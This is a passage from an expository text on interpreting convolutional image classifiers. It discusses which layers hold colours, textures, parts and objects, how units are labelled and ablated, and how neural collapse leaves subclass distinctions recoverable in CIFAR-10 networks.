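Units can also get the label "grass" easily. After only 1,108 iterations, MIT CSAIL counts 166 units above the 0.04 threshold in the fourth layer of a network, but they cover only 20 concepts. At least 19 of them are grass units, and the best of these scores 0.14, higher than any grass unit in the fifth layer late in training. A response to green or streaky areas may be enough for such a score. Even at iteration 9, 55 of 384 units in a third layer exceed the threshold, mostly with labels such as "chequered" and "sky". A count of units above 0.04 should therefore be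 compared with the count for an almost untrained network, and the variety of concepts is a better sign of learning than the number of units. Units labelled "grass" also appear in the fifth layer, which does not fit well with the claim that grass belongs to early layers.

### Other training tasks

If training produces detectors for whatever helps with the task, a different task should produce different detectors. A network trained on egomotion has to work out, without labels, how the camera moved between two pictures. According to MIT CSAIL, only 37 of the 256 units in its fifth layer match a concept closely enough to count as detectors, and they cover 13 concepts. Of the 37, 29 match textures such as "veined" or "chequered" and four match the colour red. The only object among the concepts is the sky. The best grass unit falls just below the threshold.

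Fine texture probably helps predict how the camera moved, whereas knowing that something is a lamp may add little. A network trained to predict the sound that accompanies a video frame did somewhat better on objects. MIT CSAIL lists 48 passing units and 21 concepts for it, including cars and heads, which often make noise. Bau and colleagues also found almost no colour detectors in a network that learned to colour in grey pictures, since its inputs had no colour. These explanations came after the results, and the networks differ in their training pictures as well as their tasks. The comparison therefore supports the general idea better than any one explanation.

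Retraining a single network on a new task gives a closer comparison. Zhou, Bau and colleagues trained an ImageNet network further on scenes, and 139 of the 256 units in its fifth layer still responded to the same concept afterward. Two units that had responded to dogs began responding to horses and to cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures and corrals.

### Missing words and shared units

Network Dissection can only return concepts that are in Broden. Zhou, Bau and colleagues mention the corner of a room as something a unit might detect without getting a label. The method may also not count a unit that is too specific, such as one that responds only to the legs of wooden stools, because its overlap with all the pixels labelled "chair" is tiny. A concept spread over several units goes uncounted because the method examines each unit separately. A low count for a layer is therefore weak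 evidence that the layer lacks concepts.

A unit's single label can also hide a mixture of concepts. One unit in GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, responded to both horses and dogs, and a second responded to both white ellipsoids and jet aircraft. The method keeps only the best-scoring label for each unit, and that label depends partly on the threshold. Zhou, Bau and colleagues describe one unit sensitive to paintings and another sensitive to horses. With a mask much larger than 0.5%, the best label for both is "brown", because their weaker responses cover brown things in general. Neither label is simply wrong, but "horse" describes only the strongest responses. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations using a much larger set of learned entries, are one attempt to separate such mixtures.

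### Switching units off

Later experiments switched off such units to test whether networks use them. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that switching off one unit lowered a network's overall accuracy only slightly but considerably lowered its accuracy on some classes. A unit that matters for only a few classes can therefore look unimportant when accuracy is averaged over all classes.

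*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports tests on a scene classifier with 512 units in its last convolutional layer. The researchers measured how accurately the network could tell ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing gets 50%. The intact network got 81.4%. Its accuracy fell to 64.0% with four of the most important units for ski resorts switched off, and to 53.5% with 20 switched off. Switching off those 20 units lowered its accuracy at classifying all the scenes only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%. Switching off the 492 units least important for ski resorts instead lowered that accuracy to 2.1%, so the network needs those units for other scenes.

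Some of the loss on ski resorts is unsurprising, because the researchers chose the 20 units for their importance to that class. The small loss across all scenes is more informative, because it means the damage was specific. Together with the labels, this makes it plausible that the network recognises a scene partly by detecting the objects in it.

However, the experiment doesn't confirm the labels, because switching off a unit removes all of its responses, whether or not they match its label. A unit labelled "snow" might also respond to white walls, so that label needs the same kind of test as "rider" did.

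## Where image classifiers hold colours, textures, parts and objects

Some units in the fifth convolutional layer of a scene classifier have been labelled "grass", although those labels came from one method with a low threshold. These units fit badly with the common summary that an image classifier's early layers carry easily recognised patterns, such as dirt or grass, and its late layers carry conceptual information, such as "rider".

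The summary also combines two claims that need separate evidence. The evidence that complex concepts appear only in late layers is much better than the evidence that simple patterns belong to early layers. The second claim would mean that the network drops simple patterns, or stops relying on them, in later layers.

### The patch of the image that reaches a unit

Part of that evidence is simple arithmetic. A unit in a convolutional layer takes its input from a small window of the previous layer, and each activation in that window depends on a small window of the layer before. The receptive field therefore grows from layer to layer. Its width in pixels is

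$$r(l) = r(l-1) + (k-1)\cdot j(l-1)$$

where $k$ is the width of the filter in layer $l$ and $j(l-1)$, the accumulated stride, is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions in the previous layer. The calculation starts from a single pixel, so $r(0) = 1$ and $j(0) = 1$.

VGG-16, a widely used network, has 13 convolutional layers in five groups. Its filters are three positions wide and move one position at a time, so each layer in the first group adds 2 pixels to the width of the receptive field, which is 3 pixels in the first layer and 5 in the second. A pooling step then keeps only the largest activation in each two-by-two square. This widens the receptive field to 6 pixels and doubles the stride, so each layer in the next group adds 4 pixels. Pooling after each later group widens the receptive field and doubles the stride again.

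| Last layer of each group | Pixels added by each filter in the group | Width of receptive field | Share of a 224 × 224 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_2 | 2 | 5 | 0.05% |
| conv2_2 | 4 | 14 | 0.4% |
| conv3_3 | 8 | 40 | 3% |
| conv4_3 | 16 | 92 | 17% |
| conv5_3 | 32 | 196 | 77% |

Each unit in conv1_2 receives input from a patch of the image five pixels wide. That is enough for an edge, a colour or a few blades of grass, but too small for a unit to detect a rider, however long the network trains. A patch forty pixels wide might cover an eye or some fur. These widths are upper limits, and the part of the image that affects a unit is usually smaller, as Zhou and colleagues found in the scene classifier.

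The argument rules out units that detect riders in the earliest layers, but not units that detect grass in the latest ones, because a unit that can draw on 196 pixels can still respond to a green texture anywhere among them.

### A grass detector in the fifth layer

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) became a standard reference for how features go from simple in early layers to complex in later ones. Zeiler and Fergus trained a network much like AlexNet on ImageNet and worked out which parts of a photograph had produced a given activation. To do this, they set all the other activations in the layer to zero and ran the layers' operations in reverse, back to the pixels. Pooling normally loses the position of the largest activation in each area, so they recorded these positions during the forward pass and used them in the reverse pass.

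Zeiler and Fergus applied this method to the nine strongest responses of randomly chosen channels. Channels in the second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour. Those in the third layer responded to textures, such as mesh, and to printed text. Channels in the fourth layer responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and those in the fifth responded to whole dogs and keyboards in varied poses.

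The nine photographs for one channel in the fifth layer contained objects with little in common, but the reconstructions showed that the channel responded to the grass in the background. People cite this study for the usual account, but it also found a grass detector in the last convolutional layer.

The names come from looking at nine pictures per channel, so it is unclear what weaker responses would show. However, a test supported the reconstructions. When the researchers slid a grey square across a photograph, the strongest channel's activity fell sharply once the square covered the region highlighted in the reconstruction.

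### Reading colour and texture from a ResNet

Researchers can try to read a property from a whole layer to find out whether it is present there at all, rather than what excites one channel most. Baloian, Murrugarra-Llerena and Saavedra (2021) did this in *Scalable Visual Attribute Extraction through Hidden Layers of a Residual ConvNet* to improve searches in online clothes shops. They used ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network, after ordinary training on ImageNet. Its layers come in five blocks, and the first block is a single convolutional layer.

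They collected 100 pictures of clothes for each of ten colours and 100 for each of ten textures, such as paisley, leopard print and sequins. For every block, they averaged each channel's activations over the picture, then classified each garment by the five other garments with the most similar averages. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

| Block | Colour | Texture |
|---|---|---|
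| 1 | 90.0% | 58.7% |
| 2 | 93.7% | 82.6% |
| 3 | 92.9% | 91.5% |
| 4 | 88.6% | 93.9% |
| 5 | 78.4% | 92.5% |

Colour is most readable in the second block and texture in the fourth, the order that the usual account predicts. But the peaks are shallow. Texture is almost as readable in the last block as at its best. Colour becomes less readable over the three blocks after its peak, but predictions of it are still right nearly eight times as often as guesses. Baloian and colleagues conclude that the network learns colour in its initial layers. "Learns" may be too strong, since they did not compare it with an untrained network, and Hermann and Lampinen could read colour perfectly from an AlexNet with random weights.

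*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* had reported a slightly different pattern in a set of networks that included GoogLeNet. Linear probes for colours were accurate in every layer, with no marked decline, while probes for objects became more accurate in higher layers. The networks and pictures differed, but the method of reading concepts from the layers may also explain part of the disagreement.

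In a layer with two units, the first might be 1 for red clothes and 0 for blue ones, and the second 10 for shirts and 0 for dresses. A red shirt is then (1, 10), a blue shirt (0, 10) and a red dress (1, 0). The red shirt is 1 away from the blue shirt and 10 away from the red dress, so nearest-neighbour classification labels it blue, although a linear probe that uses only the first unit would get every colour right. The later blocks may therefore still hold colour, and the figures for it may fall because other differences between garments account for more of the distance between them.

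Linear probes can also miss information, so their accuracy gives only a lower bound on what a layer contains, as *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* acknowledges. The rise in accuracy for objects shows that they become easier for a linear probe to detect, but they may already be present in earlier layers.

### What a "snake" probe reads at different depths

Probes in two layers can also succeed for different reasons. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) trained copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on a tenth of ImageNet. They trained probes at several depths to tell snakes from other things, and used a technique called TRAK to estimate how much each of the network's training photographs had contributed to the probes' predictions.

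For a "snake" probe on an early group of layers, the most important photographs showed textures common in snakes. For a "snake" probe deeper in the network, they showed complete snakes. The early probe seems to have depended largely on something like scales. A report that "snake" can be read from an early layer could therefore mislead readers about the concept found there, even if the reported accuracy is correct.

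Texture was still present in later layers. Konz and colleagues also trained probes that could use only a few activations from a late group of layers. Almost all the photographs with the highest or lowest scores on these probes had a honeycomb pattern that looked like snake skin.

A second concept was the boundary between a finely detailed area and a smooth one, such as pomegranate seeds against a plain background. Unlike the first, probes detected it best in the middle of the network and less well near either end. The test set had only 20 pictures, so the exact depth at which detection peaks is uncertain, but other researchers had found units for such boundaries at intermediate depths in a different network.

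Accuracy for snakes, by contrast, kept rising towards the output, probably because 17 of ImageNet's classes are snakes and training therefore rewarded the network for recognising them. "Snake" is not strictly a latent concept, because those labels together already define it. The labels did not support the boundary in this way, and Konz and colleagues suggest that the later layers absorb it into concepts that the labels do support.

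The snake probe did not depend on a few especially good examples. When the researchers removed the 10,000 most influential of roughly 128,000 photographs and retrained the networks, new probes in the same late layers were as accurate as before.

### Counting units with a language-and-image model

Probes search for one named concept at a time. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) labels every unit in a network, as Network Dissection did, but without needing outlines of objects. The method collects the images that activate a unit most and crops them to the relevant part. It then passes the crops to CLIP, a model that turns images and text into lists of numbers, which are close together when an image matches a description. The unit gets the label, from a long list, whose numbers are closest to the average for its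 crops, provided that the label fits better than an empty description.

In a well-trained ResNet-50, relatively more units matched colours and textures in the lower layers, and relatively more matched animals and objects in the higher ones. In the last layer, 146 of the 2,048 units matched "dog", far more than the 34 that matched "insect". This is unsurprising, since ImageNet contains many dog breeds.

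Dreyer and colleagues also tested how well such labels fit. For each label, an image generator made 40 pictures, and the researchers measured a unit's average response to them. They scored the label by where this response fell between the weakest and strongest that any label produced:

$$\phi = \frac{a(\text{label}) - a_{\min}}{a_{\max} - a_{\min}}$$

A score of 1 means that no other label activates the unit more. With ImageNet's class names as labels, the method's labels scored 0.754 in the last block, compared with 0.055 for random labels. In the earliest block tested, the method's labels scored 0.577 and random labels scored 0.482. With labels from Broden, which include textures and colours, the scores in that block were even closer, at 0.534 and 0.505.

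The labels are therefore useful in layers near the output but hardly better than chance in layers near the image. Dreyer and colleagues think that the available words may not suit early units, which respond about equally to many of them. This makes the count by layer less reliable in the early layers, where the claim about simple patterns depends on it. Early units surely do something simpler than detecting dogs, but there is little evidence that "striped" or "green" is the right name for a particular unit.

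The list of labels also makes the claim about dirt and grass awkward to test. It puts "grass" under vegetation, with trees and flowers, and "dirt track" under scenes, with kitchens and airports, rather than classing either as a texture. If someone found that textures dominate the early layers and that vegetation appears later, both findings would be about grass.

### Assembling parts into objects

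If late concepts are combinations of earlier ones, we should be able to trace the parts. *Summit* does this for InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet. The activation map of channel $j$ in a convolutional layer is a sum of separate contributions from the channels before it:

$$Y_j = \sum_i X_i * K_i^{(j)}$$

Here $X_i$ is the map of channel $i$ in the previous layer, $K_i^{(j)}$ is the part of the filter that applies to it, and $*$ means sliding the filter over the map. For every photograph in a class, *Summit* takes the highest value in each contribution and records the five channels that contribute most. It then counts how often each link appears across the class. It selects the important part of the network using these counts and how often each channel is among the most active.

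For the class "white wolf", earlier layers contain channels for fur, ears and eyes, which feed channels for faces and bodies in later layers. For the tench, a freshwater fish, the same procedure found a channel for hands holding a fish, which draws on channels for scales, people and fish. The network classifies tench accurately, presumably in part because anglers often photograph their catch. Channels for a rider and a horse could combine in the same way in a riding photograph.

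*Summit* also compares classes by how often they activate the same channels. By this measure, the "horsecart" class, described earlier, resembles machines, then animals, then machines again across successive layers, so the progression from part to whole does not mean that each class becomes steadily more abstract.

A large contribution in these graphs is not necessarily decisive. In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis avoid relying on single channels. Their program takes photographs of one class and divides each into regions with similar activations. It works backwards from the last layer, subdividing the regions as it goes. Within each layer, it then groups similar regions from different photographs, and each group is a candidate concept.

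To measure how much an earlier concept contributes to a later one, the program finds the direction that a probe uses to recognise the earlier concept. For each image region that belongs to the later concept, it calculates whether a tiny step in that direction would move the later layer's activations towards the later concept's centre. The strength of the link is the share of regions where it would. If a step towards "wheel" has this effect in 80 of 100 regions, the link has a strength of 0.8.

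For the class "tow truck", the eighth convolutional layer of VGG-16, with a receptive field of 60 pixels, has separate concepts for wheels and asphalt. Both contribute to a concept in the ninth layer that Kowal and colleagues describe as a wheel on the road. In the second layer, where the receptive field is only 5 pixels, oriented patterns and the colour brown contribute to a concept of green and brown stripes in a particular direction.

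In the network's last convolutional layer, one concept covers tow trucks and another covers the road, trees, people and the car being towed. Both strongly affect the classification. Across several networks, including transformers, the number of concepts for a class settled at about two in the final layer, usually one for the object and one for its background. When Kowal and colleagues examined every layer for ten classes, the number peaked at around 20, roughly a third of the way through the network.

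These counts depend partly on the method. The program subdivides later regions to get earlier ones, so it necessarily finds smaller pieces in early layers, and researchers have to decide how to prune groups that look like noise. But the concepts do seem to matter for classification, since suppressing a concept's direction reduced accuracy faster than suppressing a random direction across 50 classes.

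### Why late layers keep texture

The background concept in the last layer shows that a network can still represent context there. In a different experiment, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021, *Shape or Texture*) estimated how much of each part of ResNet-50 represents texture and how much represents shape. They define shape as an object's outline, whatever the object is.

They repainted every photograph in a collection with five different textures. Two versions of one photograph share a shape but not a texture, whereas photographs of a dog and a bus that have been through the same repainting share a texture but not a shape. If a unit's activations for the two pictures in a texture-sharing pair are highly correlated over many such pairs, the unit carries information about texture. Given a correlation of $\rho$ and activations that follow a bell curve, the two pictures' activations share at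 least

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\rho^2)$$

of information. The researchers added up the correlations for texture and for shape in each block and converted the totals into shares of the block's units, leaving a remainder for everything else.

| Block of ResNet-50 | Texture | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.2% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| 3 | 39.5% | 14.6% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 15.3% |
| 5 | 33.8% | 17.0% |

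Texture declines and shape increases, as the usual account suggests, but the last block still has twice as much texture as shape. The percentages are not literal counts. Islam and colleagues also measured a BagNet, a version of ResNet-50 in which no receptive field is wider than 9 pixels. None of its units can cover the outline of an ordinary object, yet the method assigned 276 of the 2,048 units in its last block to shape, compared with 349 in the normal network. Some of the features counted as shape must therefore be very local. The comparison is still informative, because the BagNet had more texture units (841 against 692), as we would expect if small receptive fields push a network towards texture.

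The normal network probably keeps so much texture in its last block because of the pictures it trained on. Receptive fields can't explain it, since they are large in that block. Islam and colleagues examined another ResNet-50 trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet repainted so that texture is a poor guide to the label. In its last block, texture was lower than in the normal network, at 23.3%, and shape was higher, at 26.2%. In the first block, the figures were the same for both networks. So early layers hold texture whether or not it predicts the label, whereas late layers seem to hold more of it when it does.

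Texture often helps identify ImageNet classes, such as dog breeds. Dreyer and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50 on the Komondor, a dog whose white coat looks like a mop. The less extensively trained version used a mop-like concept for both the dog and mops, while the better-trained version had a concept specific to the dog. Both concepts represent texture, and the dog-specific one belongs in a late layer as naturally as a concept for an ear or a wheel does.

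### Readable, most readable, used

A concept can first become readable in one layer, be easiest to read in another and affect the network's answer in a third. Texture in the clothes pictures was readable in the first block and easiest to read in the fourth, but we can't infer from this where the network depends on texture.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* measures this influence by asking how the score for a class would respond to a small change in a layer's activations. If $v$ is the direction of a concept in layer $l$, $f_l(x)$ is the layer's activations for photograph $x$, and $h_{l,k}$ turns those activations into the score for class $k$, the sensitivity is

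$$S = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

In the toy horse classifier with the score A + B, the gradient is (1, 1). The sensitivity to a direction is its dot product with the gradient. The direction from heads to bodies is (1, −1), so its sensitivity is 1 − 1 = 0, and moving along it does not change the score. The direction for grass is (1, 1), so its sensitivity is 2. The published measure for a class is the share of its photographs with a positive sensitivity.

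Stripes influenced the score for "zebra" from earlier layers of GoogLeNet on. The influence of race on the score for "ping-pong ball", a class whose photographs often show players of one ethnicity, grew closer to the output. The measure can produce false alarms because even a random set of pictures defines some direction. Dots appeared to matter for zebras in one middle layer, but when the researchers repeated the analysis with many different sets of comparison pictures, only stripes had a consistent influence.

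*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* tested whether the measure reflects what networks actually use by training four networks on pictures of zebras, taxis and cucumbers with captions written on them, varying how often the captions were right. Removing the captions then showed how much each network relied on them. The networks relied mainly on the picture for taxis, but for cucumbers this varied, and the paper reports that the sensitivities followed the same pattern. However, a tiny change in activations may not correspond to any possible photograph. An effect that starts from an early layer also has to pass through all the later ones, so it doesn't show that the network finished processing stripes early on.

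The evidence on which layers represent grass is now fairly clear. Its green, streaky texture can be read from the early layers, possibly even before any training, but a unit that can tell a lawn from a green carpet or a striped jumper can only be in a later layer.

Grass can also influence what late units represent. Dreyer and colleagues traced the contributions to a long-fur unit that is important for the class "ox" and found that it drew on a grass concept in the layer below. They conclude that the unit responds to long-furred animals on green grass, which is more than just a texture or an animal. Probes for "ox" and "grass" would probably both succeed in that layer.

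Dreyer and colleagues tested how much such surroundings can affect the same network's answers, using generated pictures of palm trees, carts and people rather than grass, with no ox in them. When the pictures contained only one of these features, the scores for "ox" stayed clearly below those for real photographs of oxen. When they showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of them.

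The evidence on dirt is more limited because none of these studies tested it directly. Perhaps the nearest substitute is asphalt, another rough ground surface, which appeared as a separate concept in the eighth of 13 layers in VGG-16. Brown, which might be all that a very small patch of dirt shows, appeared in the first layer.

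## CIFAR-10 trained with five labels instead of ten

Late layers seem to keep more texture when it helps to predict the label, but they can also keep differences between subclasses that share a label, which don't help. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) trained a network on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs that Böhm and colleagues mapped, after merging its ten classes into five. They recovered the original ten classes from the last layer with over 93% accuracy. We would expect the differences within each merged class to fade by that layer, because they don't help to predict the label and neural collapse seems to guarantee that they fade.

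### Why collapse seems to leave nothing over

For *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 networks of three designs on seven image collections. They continued training after the networks classified nearly every training image correctly. The loss, which measures how far the output probabilities are from the labels, is still above zero at that point, so the weights keep changing.

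During this terminal phase, the representations of each class moved closer to their average, the class centre. The centres spread out until they were all the same distance apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle for three classes or a regular tetrahedron for four. The last layer's weights for each class came to point towards that class's centre, and the network came to assign each input to the class with the nearest centre.

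If collapse were complete, two photographs with the same label would have identical representations, and neither clustering nor a probe could tell them apart. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes collapse as suppressing all information about a class except its label.

Early theory supported the same conclusion. Many proofs of collapse treat each photograph's representation as a list of numbers that training can set freely, ignoring that a network has to compute it from pixels. Such a model leaves out what the photographs show, so the best arrangement of the representations can depend only on the labels. This simplification makes the proofs manageable, but they can't show whether a real network would represent a dog and an airplane alike if both had the same label.

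### A measure close to zero

To measure collapse, Papyan and colleagues compare two kinds of scatter. Let $h_{i,c}$ be the last-layer representation of photograph $i$ in class $c$, $\mu_c$ the centre of the class, and $\mu_G$ the average over all photographs. The within-class scatter $\Sigma_W$ and the between-class scatter $\Sigma_B$ are

$$\Sigma_W = \mathrm{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B = \mathrm{Ave}_{c}\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top$$

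and the measure, which researchers call NC1, is

$$\mathrm{NC1} = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, Tr sums a matrix's diagonal entries, and $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, which works like division but ignores directions in which the class centres don't differ. NC1 is therefore roughly the scatter within classes divided by the scatter between them.

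Suppose a last layer has two units. The "horse" class is centred at (0, 0) and the "car" class at (10, 0). Images of horses' heads lie around (−0.05, 0) and images of full bodies around (0.05, 0), so the two subclasses are 0.1 apart. Within each subclass, both activations have a standard deviation of 0.005. The "car" class also has two subclasses, with the same gap and spread.

Along the first unit, the within-class scatter is 0.05² + 0.005² = 0.002525 and the between-class scatter is 5² = 25. NC1 is 0.002525 / 25 / 2, or about 0.00005, which is small enough to count as collapsed. Yet the midpoint between heads and bodies is ten standard deviations from the centre of either group, so a linear boundary there would separate them with almost no errors. The probe would need weights about 100 times as large as one that separates horses from cars, because the gap is 100 times smaller. A probe with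 a strong penalty on large weights could therefore fail to separate heads from bodies.

NC1 can also be tiny when the gap between heads and bodies is large. If they differ along the second unit instead, the pseudoinverse removes the difference, because the centres of "horse" and "car" don't differ in that direction. NC1 then falls to 0.0000005, and it would stay there even if heads and bodies were 10 apart. Five class centres span only four dimensions of a layer with hundreds of units, so NC1 leaves out differences in many directions.

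Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse* by dividing the total within-class scatter by the total scatter, counting every direction. In the example with heads and bodies 10 apart along the second unit, their measure is about 0.5. This is far above their threshold for a collapsed layer, which is about 0.2 or lower.

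### Airplanes and dogs under one label

Yang and colleagues merged the classes by their position in CIFAR-10's list, so each label covered two largely unrelated classes: airplanes and dogs, cars and frogs, birds and horses, cats and ships, deer and trucks. They trained ResNet-18 on these five labels for 350 passes through the training photographs (epochs). Measured with the five labels, NC1 fell towards zero and the class centres spread out evenly, so collapse occurred.

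They then used the original ten classes, which the network had never received, to compute the average squared distance between the representations of every pair of classes:

$$D_{ij} = \frac{1}{n_i n_j}\sum_{u=1}^{n_i}\sum_{v=1}^{n_j}\left\|h_u^{(i)}-h_v^{(j)}\right\|^2$$

The sums run over the $n_i$ photographs in class $i$ and the $n_j$ in class $j$. When $i$ and $j$ are the same, the result measures the spread of that class. In the toy example, the result is 0.0001 among heads, 0.0101 between heads and bodies, and about 100 between horses and cars. Complete collapse would make the first two values equal.

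For ResNet-18, distances within each original class shrank first, and distances between merged classes, such as airplanes and dogs, shrank later. When the network finally made no mistakes on the training photographs, airplanes were still closer to other airplanes than to dogs. Training for 1,000 epochs did not remove the difference.

Yang and colleagues tried nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and some produced clearer subclasses than others. They got similar results when they merged the classes at random and when they used DenseNet, another convolutional network.

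### Recovering the ten classes

To find out how much of the original ten-class division remained, the researchers tried to reconstruct it. For each of the five merged labels, they used t-SNE to reduce the last-layer representations of the training photographs to two dimensions, then split them into two groups with k-means, which gave ten groups in total. They trained a linear probe on the original activations to predict these groups, then compared its predictions on new photographs with CIFAR-10's real classes.

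The probe was more than 93% accurate, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. If k-means had split each merged class arbitrarily, its accuracy would have been about 50%.

This procedure still used some outside knowledge. The researchers set k-means to find two groups under each label because they knew that each label covered two classes. The groups had no names, so the researchers reported the best of the 32 ways to match two groups under each of five labels with the real classes. Choosing the best match can't explain the 93% result, and knowing the number of groups probably helped more.

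t-SNE can enlarge tiny gaps and make groups look more distinct than they are. This is less of a concern here because the class distances and the final test don't depend on t-SNE; the probe in that test uses the original activations. The groups also matched the real classes on new photographs, which would be unlikely if t-SNE had produced them artificially.

Yang and colleagues found the groups in the training photographs, where collapse was strongest. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 whose representations collapsed on CIFAR-10's training photographs did not show the same collapse on test photographs, so subclasses visible only in test photographs would have been weak evidence.

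The network may keep the distinction without using it, as the toy horse classifier did with bodies and heads. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) calls a representation sufficient if it contains enough information to give the best possible answer, and minimal if it contains nothing more. ResNet-18's representation isn't minimal for the five labels, because it keeps airplanes and dogs apart.

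### Twenty labels for ten classes

Yang and colleagues also randomly split each CIFAR-10 class in two and trained ResNet-18 on the resulting 20 labels. The two halves of "horse", for example, contain the same sorts of pictures, so a network can fit these labels only by memorising which photograph belongs to which half.

| Training labels | Early in training | After 350 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 merged labels | Each original class is close together, and merged classes are still apart | Merged classes are close together, but each original class is closer still |
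| 20 random labels | The two halves of each original class are close together | The halves are further apart, but the original ten classes are still recognisable |

With both sets of labels, the representations formed roughly ten groups early in training, although the network was never given ten labels. The labels influenced the groups more later in training. A plausible reason is that the network can separate horses from ships using features that many photographs share, but must memorise individual photographs to learn the random halves.

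The result for the merged labels fits Nguyen and Kornblith's account, because birds and horses look so different that the network probably learned separate features for each. Collapse then moves the two groups closer together without fully merging them.

The random labels also show that a cluster in the last layer need not correspond to anything visible. Training can separate two halves of a class on the training photographs even though no one could tell which half a new photograph belongs to.

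### A theorem about four clusters

Yang and colleagues proved that subclasses can stay apart in a much simpler setting. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers from one of four clusters:

$$x = \mu^{(p)} + \xi$$

Here $\mu^{(p)}$ is the centre of cluster $p$, and $\xi$ is random noise with variance $\kappa^2$ in each coordinate. The four centres have the same length, $\tau$, and are at right angles to one another. Clusters 1 and 2 are labelled +1, and clusters 3 and 4 are labelled −1.

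The network has one hidden layer of $m$ units, and its output is the sum of their activations:

$$f(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{m}\sigma(w_r \cdot x)$$

The function $\sigma(z)$ equals $z^3/3$ for $z$ between −1 and 1 and continues as a straight line outside that range. Training starts from small random weights $w_r$ and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the loss $-y f(x)/2$, where $y$ is the label.

The theorem concerns the hidden activations $h(x)$ after a certain number of training steps. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ come from cluster 1 and $x_3$ comes from cluster 2, then with high probability

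$$\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\| \ll \|h(x_1)-h(x_3)\|$$

so inputs from the same cluster are much closer together than inputs from different clusters with the same label.

The proof follows how each unit's weights change in one training step. With learning rate $\eta$ and $n$ training inputs, the change is

$$\Delta w_r = \frac{\eta}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(w_r\cdot x_i)^2\,x_i$$

All $n/4$ inputs in cluster 1 contain the same centre, so together they push the weights in that direction. Each input also pushes the weights in the direction of its own noise, but no other input pushes comparably hard in that direction. The weights therefore align much more with the centres than with the noise, and each unit responds almost equally to every input from the same cluster.

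The network keeps clusters 1 and 2 distinct because of its random starting weights. About a quarter of the units begin with a positive response to cluster 1 and a negative response to cluster 2. During the period that the proof covers, training increases the positive response and moves the negative one towards zero, but not past it. These units therefore continue to distinguish the clusters, although training on the labels never rewards this.

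The proof's conditions are far from those of the experiment. The number of inputs must be much smaller than the cube root of $d$, which is about 14.5 for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph. The noise must also be small compared with $\tau$. The proof covers training only while the activations are still small, long before the terminal phase. It helps explain why groups from the input appear early in training, but not why they survive collapse.

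### Subclasses that look alike

Placing the centres at right angles is a strong assumption, because it means that clusters with the same label have nothing in common. That is roughly true of airplanes and dogs, but most labels group things that look alike.

Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024) analysed the opposite case in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*. In their model, each subclass has its own feature and shares another with the rest of its superclass. For example, all cats might share an ear shape, while each breed has its own fur. They proved that a two-layer network trained only on the broad labels learns the shared features well but the subclass features poorly, so it fails on a substantial share of inputs that lack the shared feature, such as a close-up of fur. Training on the subclass labels avoids this failure.

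The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about what the subclasses share. Yang and colleagues also varied how similar the subclasses were in an experiment with artificial clusters. They divided the average squared distance between subclasses with the same label by the average within a subclass, which gives about 1 if the subclasses are indistinguishable. The ratio was high only when the subclasses were sufficiently different. ResNet-18 also mixed similar subclasses, such as bicycles and motorcycles, when trained on natural superclasses, so the 93% on CIFAR-10 is probably close to the best case.

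### Subclass units in a 2016 network

An earlier study seems to contradict the five-label result. Li, Jia and Wang (2016), in *Automatic Discoveries of Physical and Semantic Concepts via Association Priors*, trained networks on broad labels and found units for subclasses only when they made units compete in groups. They used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 superclasses of five. The second-to-last layer had 100 units in 20 groups, one per superclass, and each superclass's score was the highest activation in its group.

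They built the competition into the activation function. If the inputs to the units in a group are $a_1, \dots, a_5$, the activation of unit $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{1+\sum_{k=1}^{5} e^{a_k}}$$

For inputs of 3, 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first two activations are about 0.75 and 0.10, so the first input is three times the second but its activation is more than seven times as large. The 1 in the denominator allows all the activations in the group to be close to zero at once.

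After training, the researchers recorded the most active unit in the correct group for each test photograph. They then named each unit after the subclass for which it was recorded most often. They repeated the procedure with a control network that had the same groups but no competition.

| | CIFAR-100 | Small version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| With competition | 43.96% | 35.40% |
| Without competition | 22.47% | 9.83% |
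| Chance | 20.00% | 17.33% |

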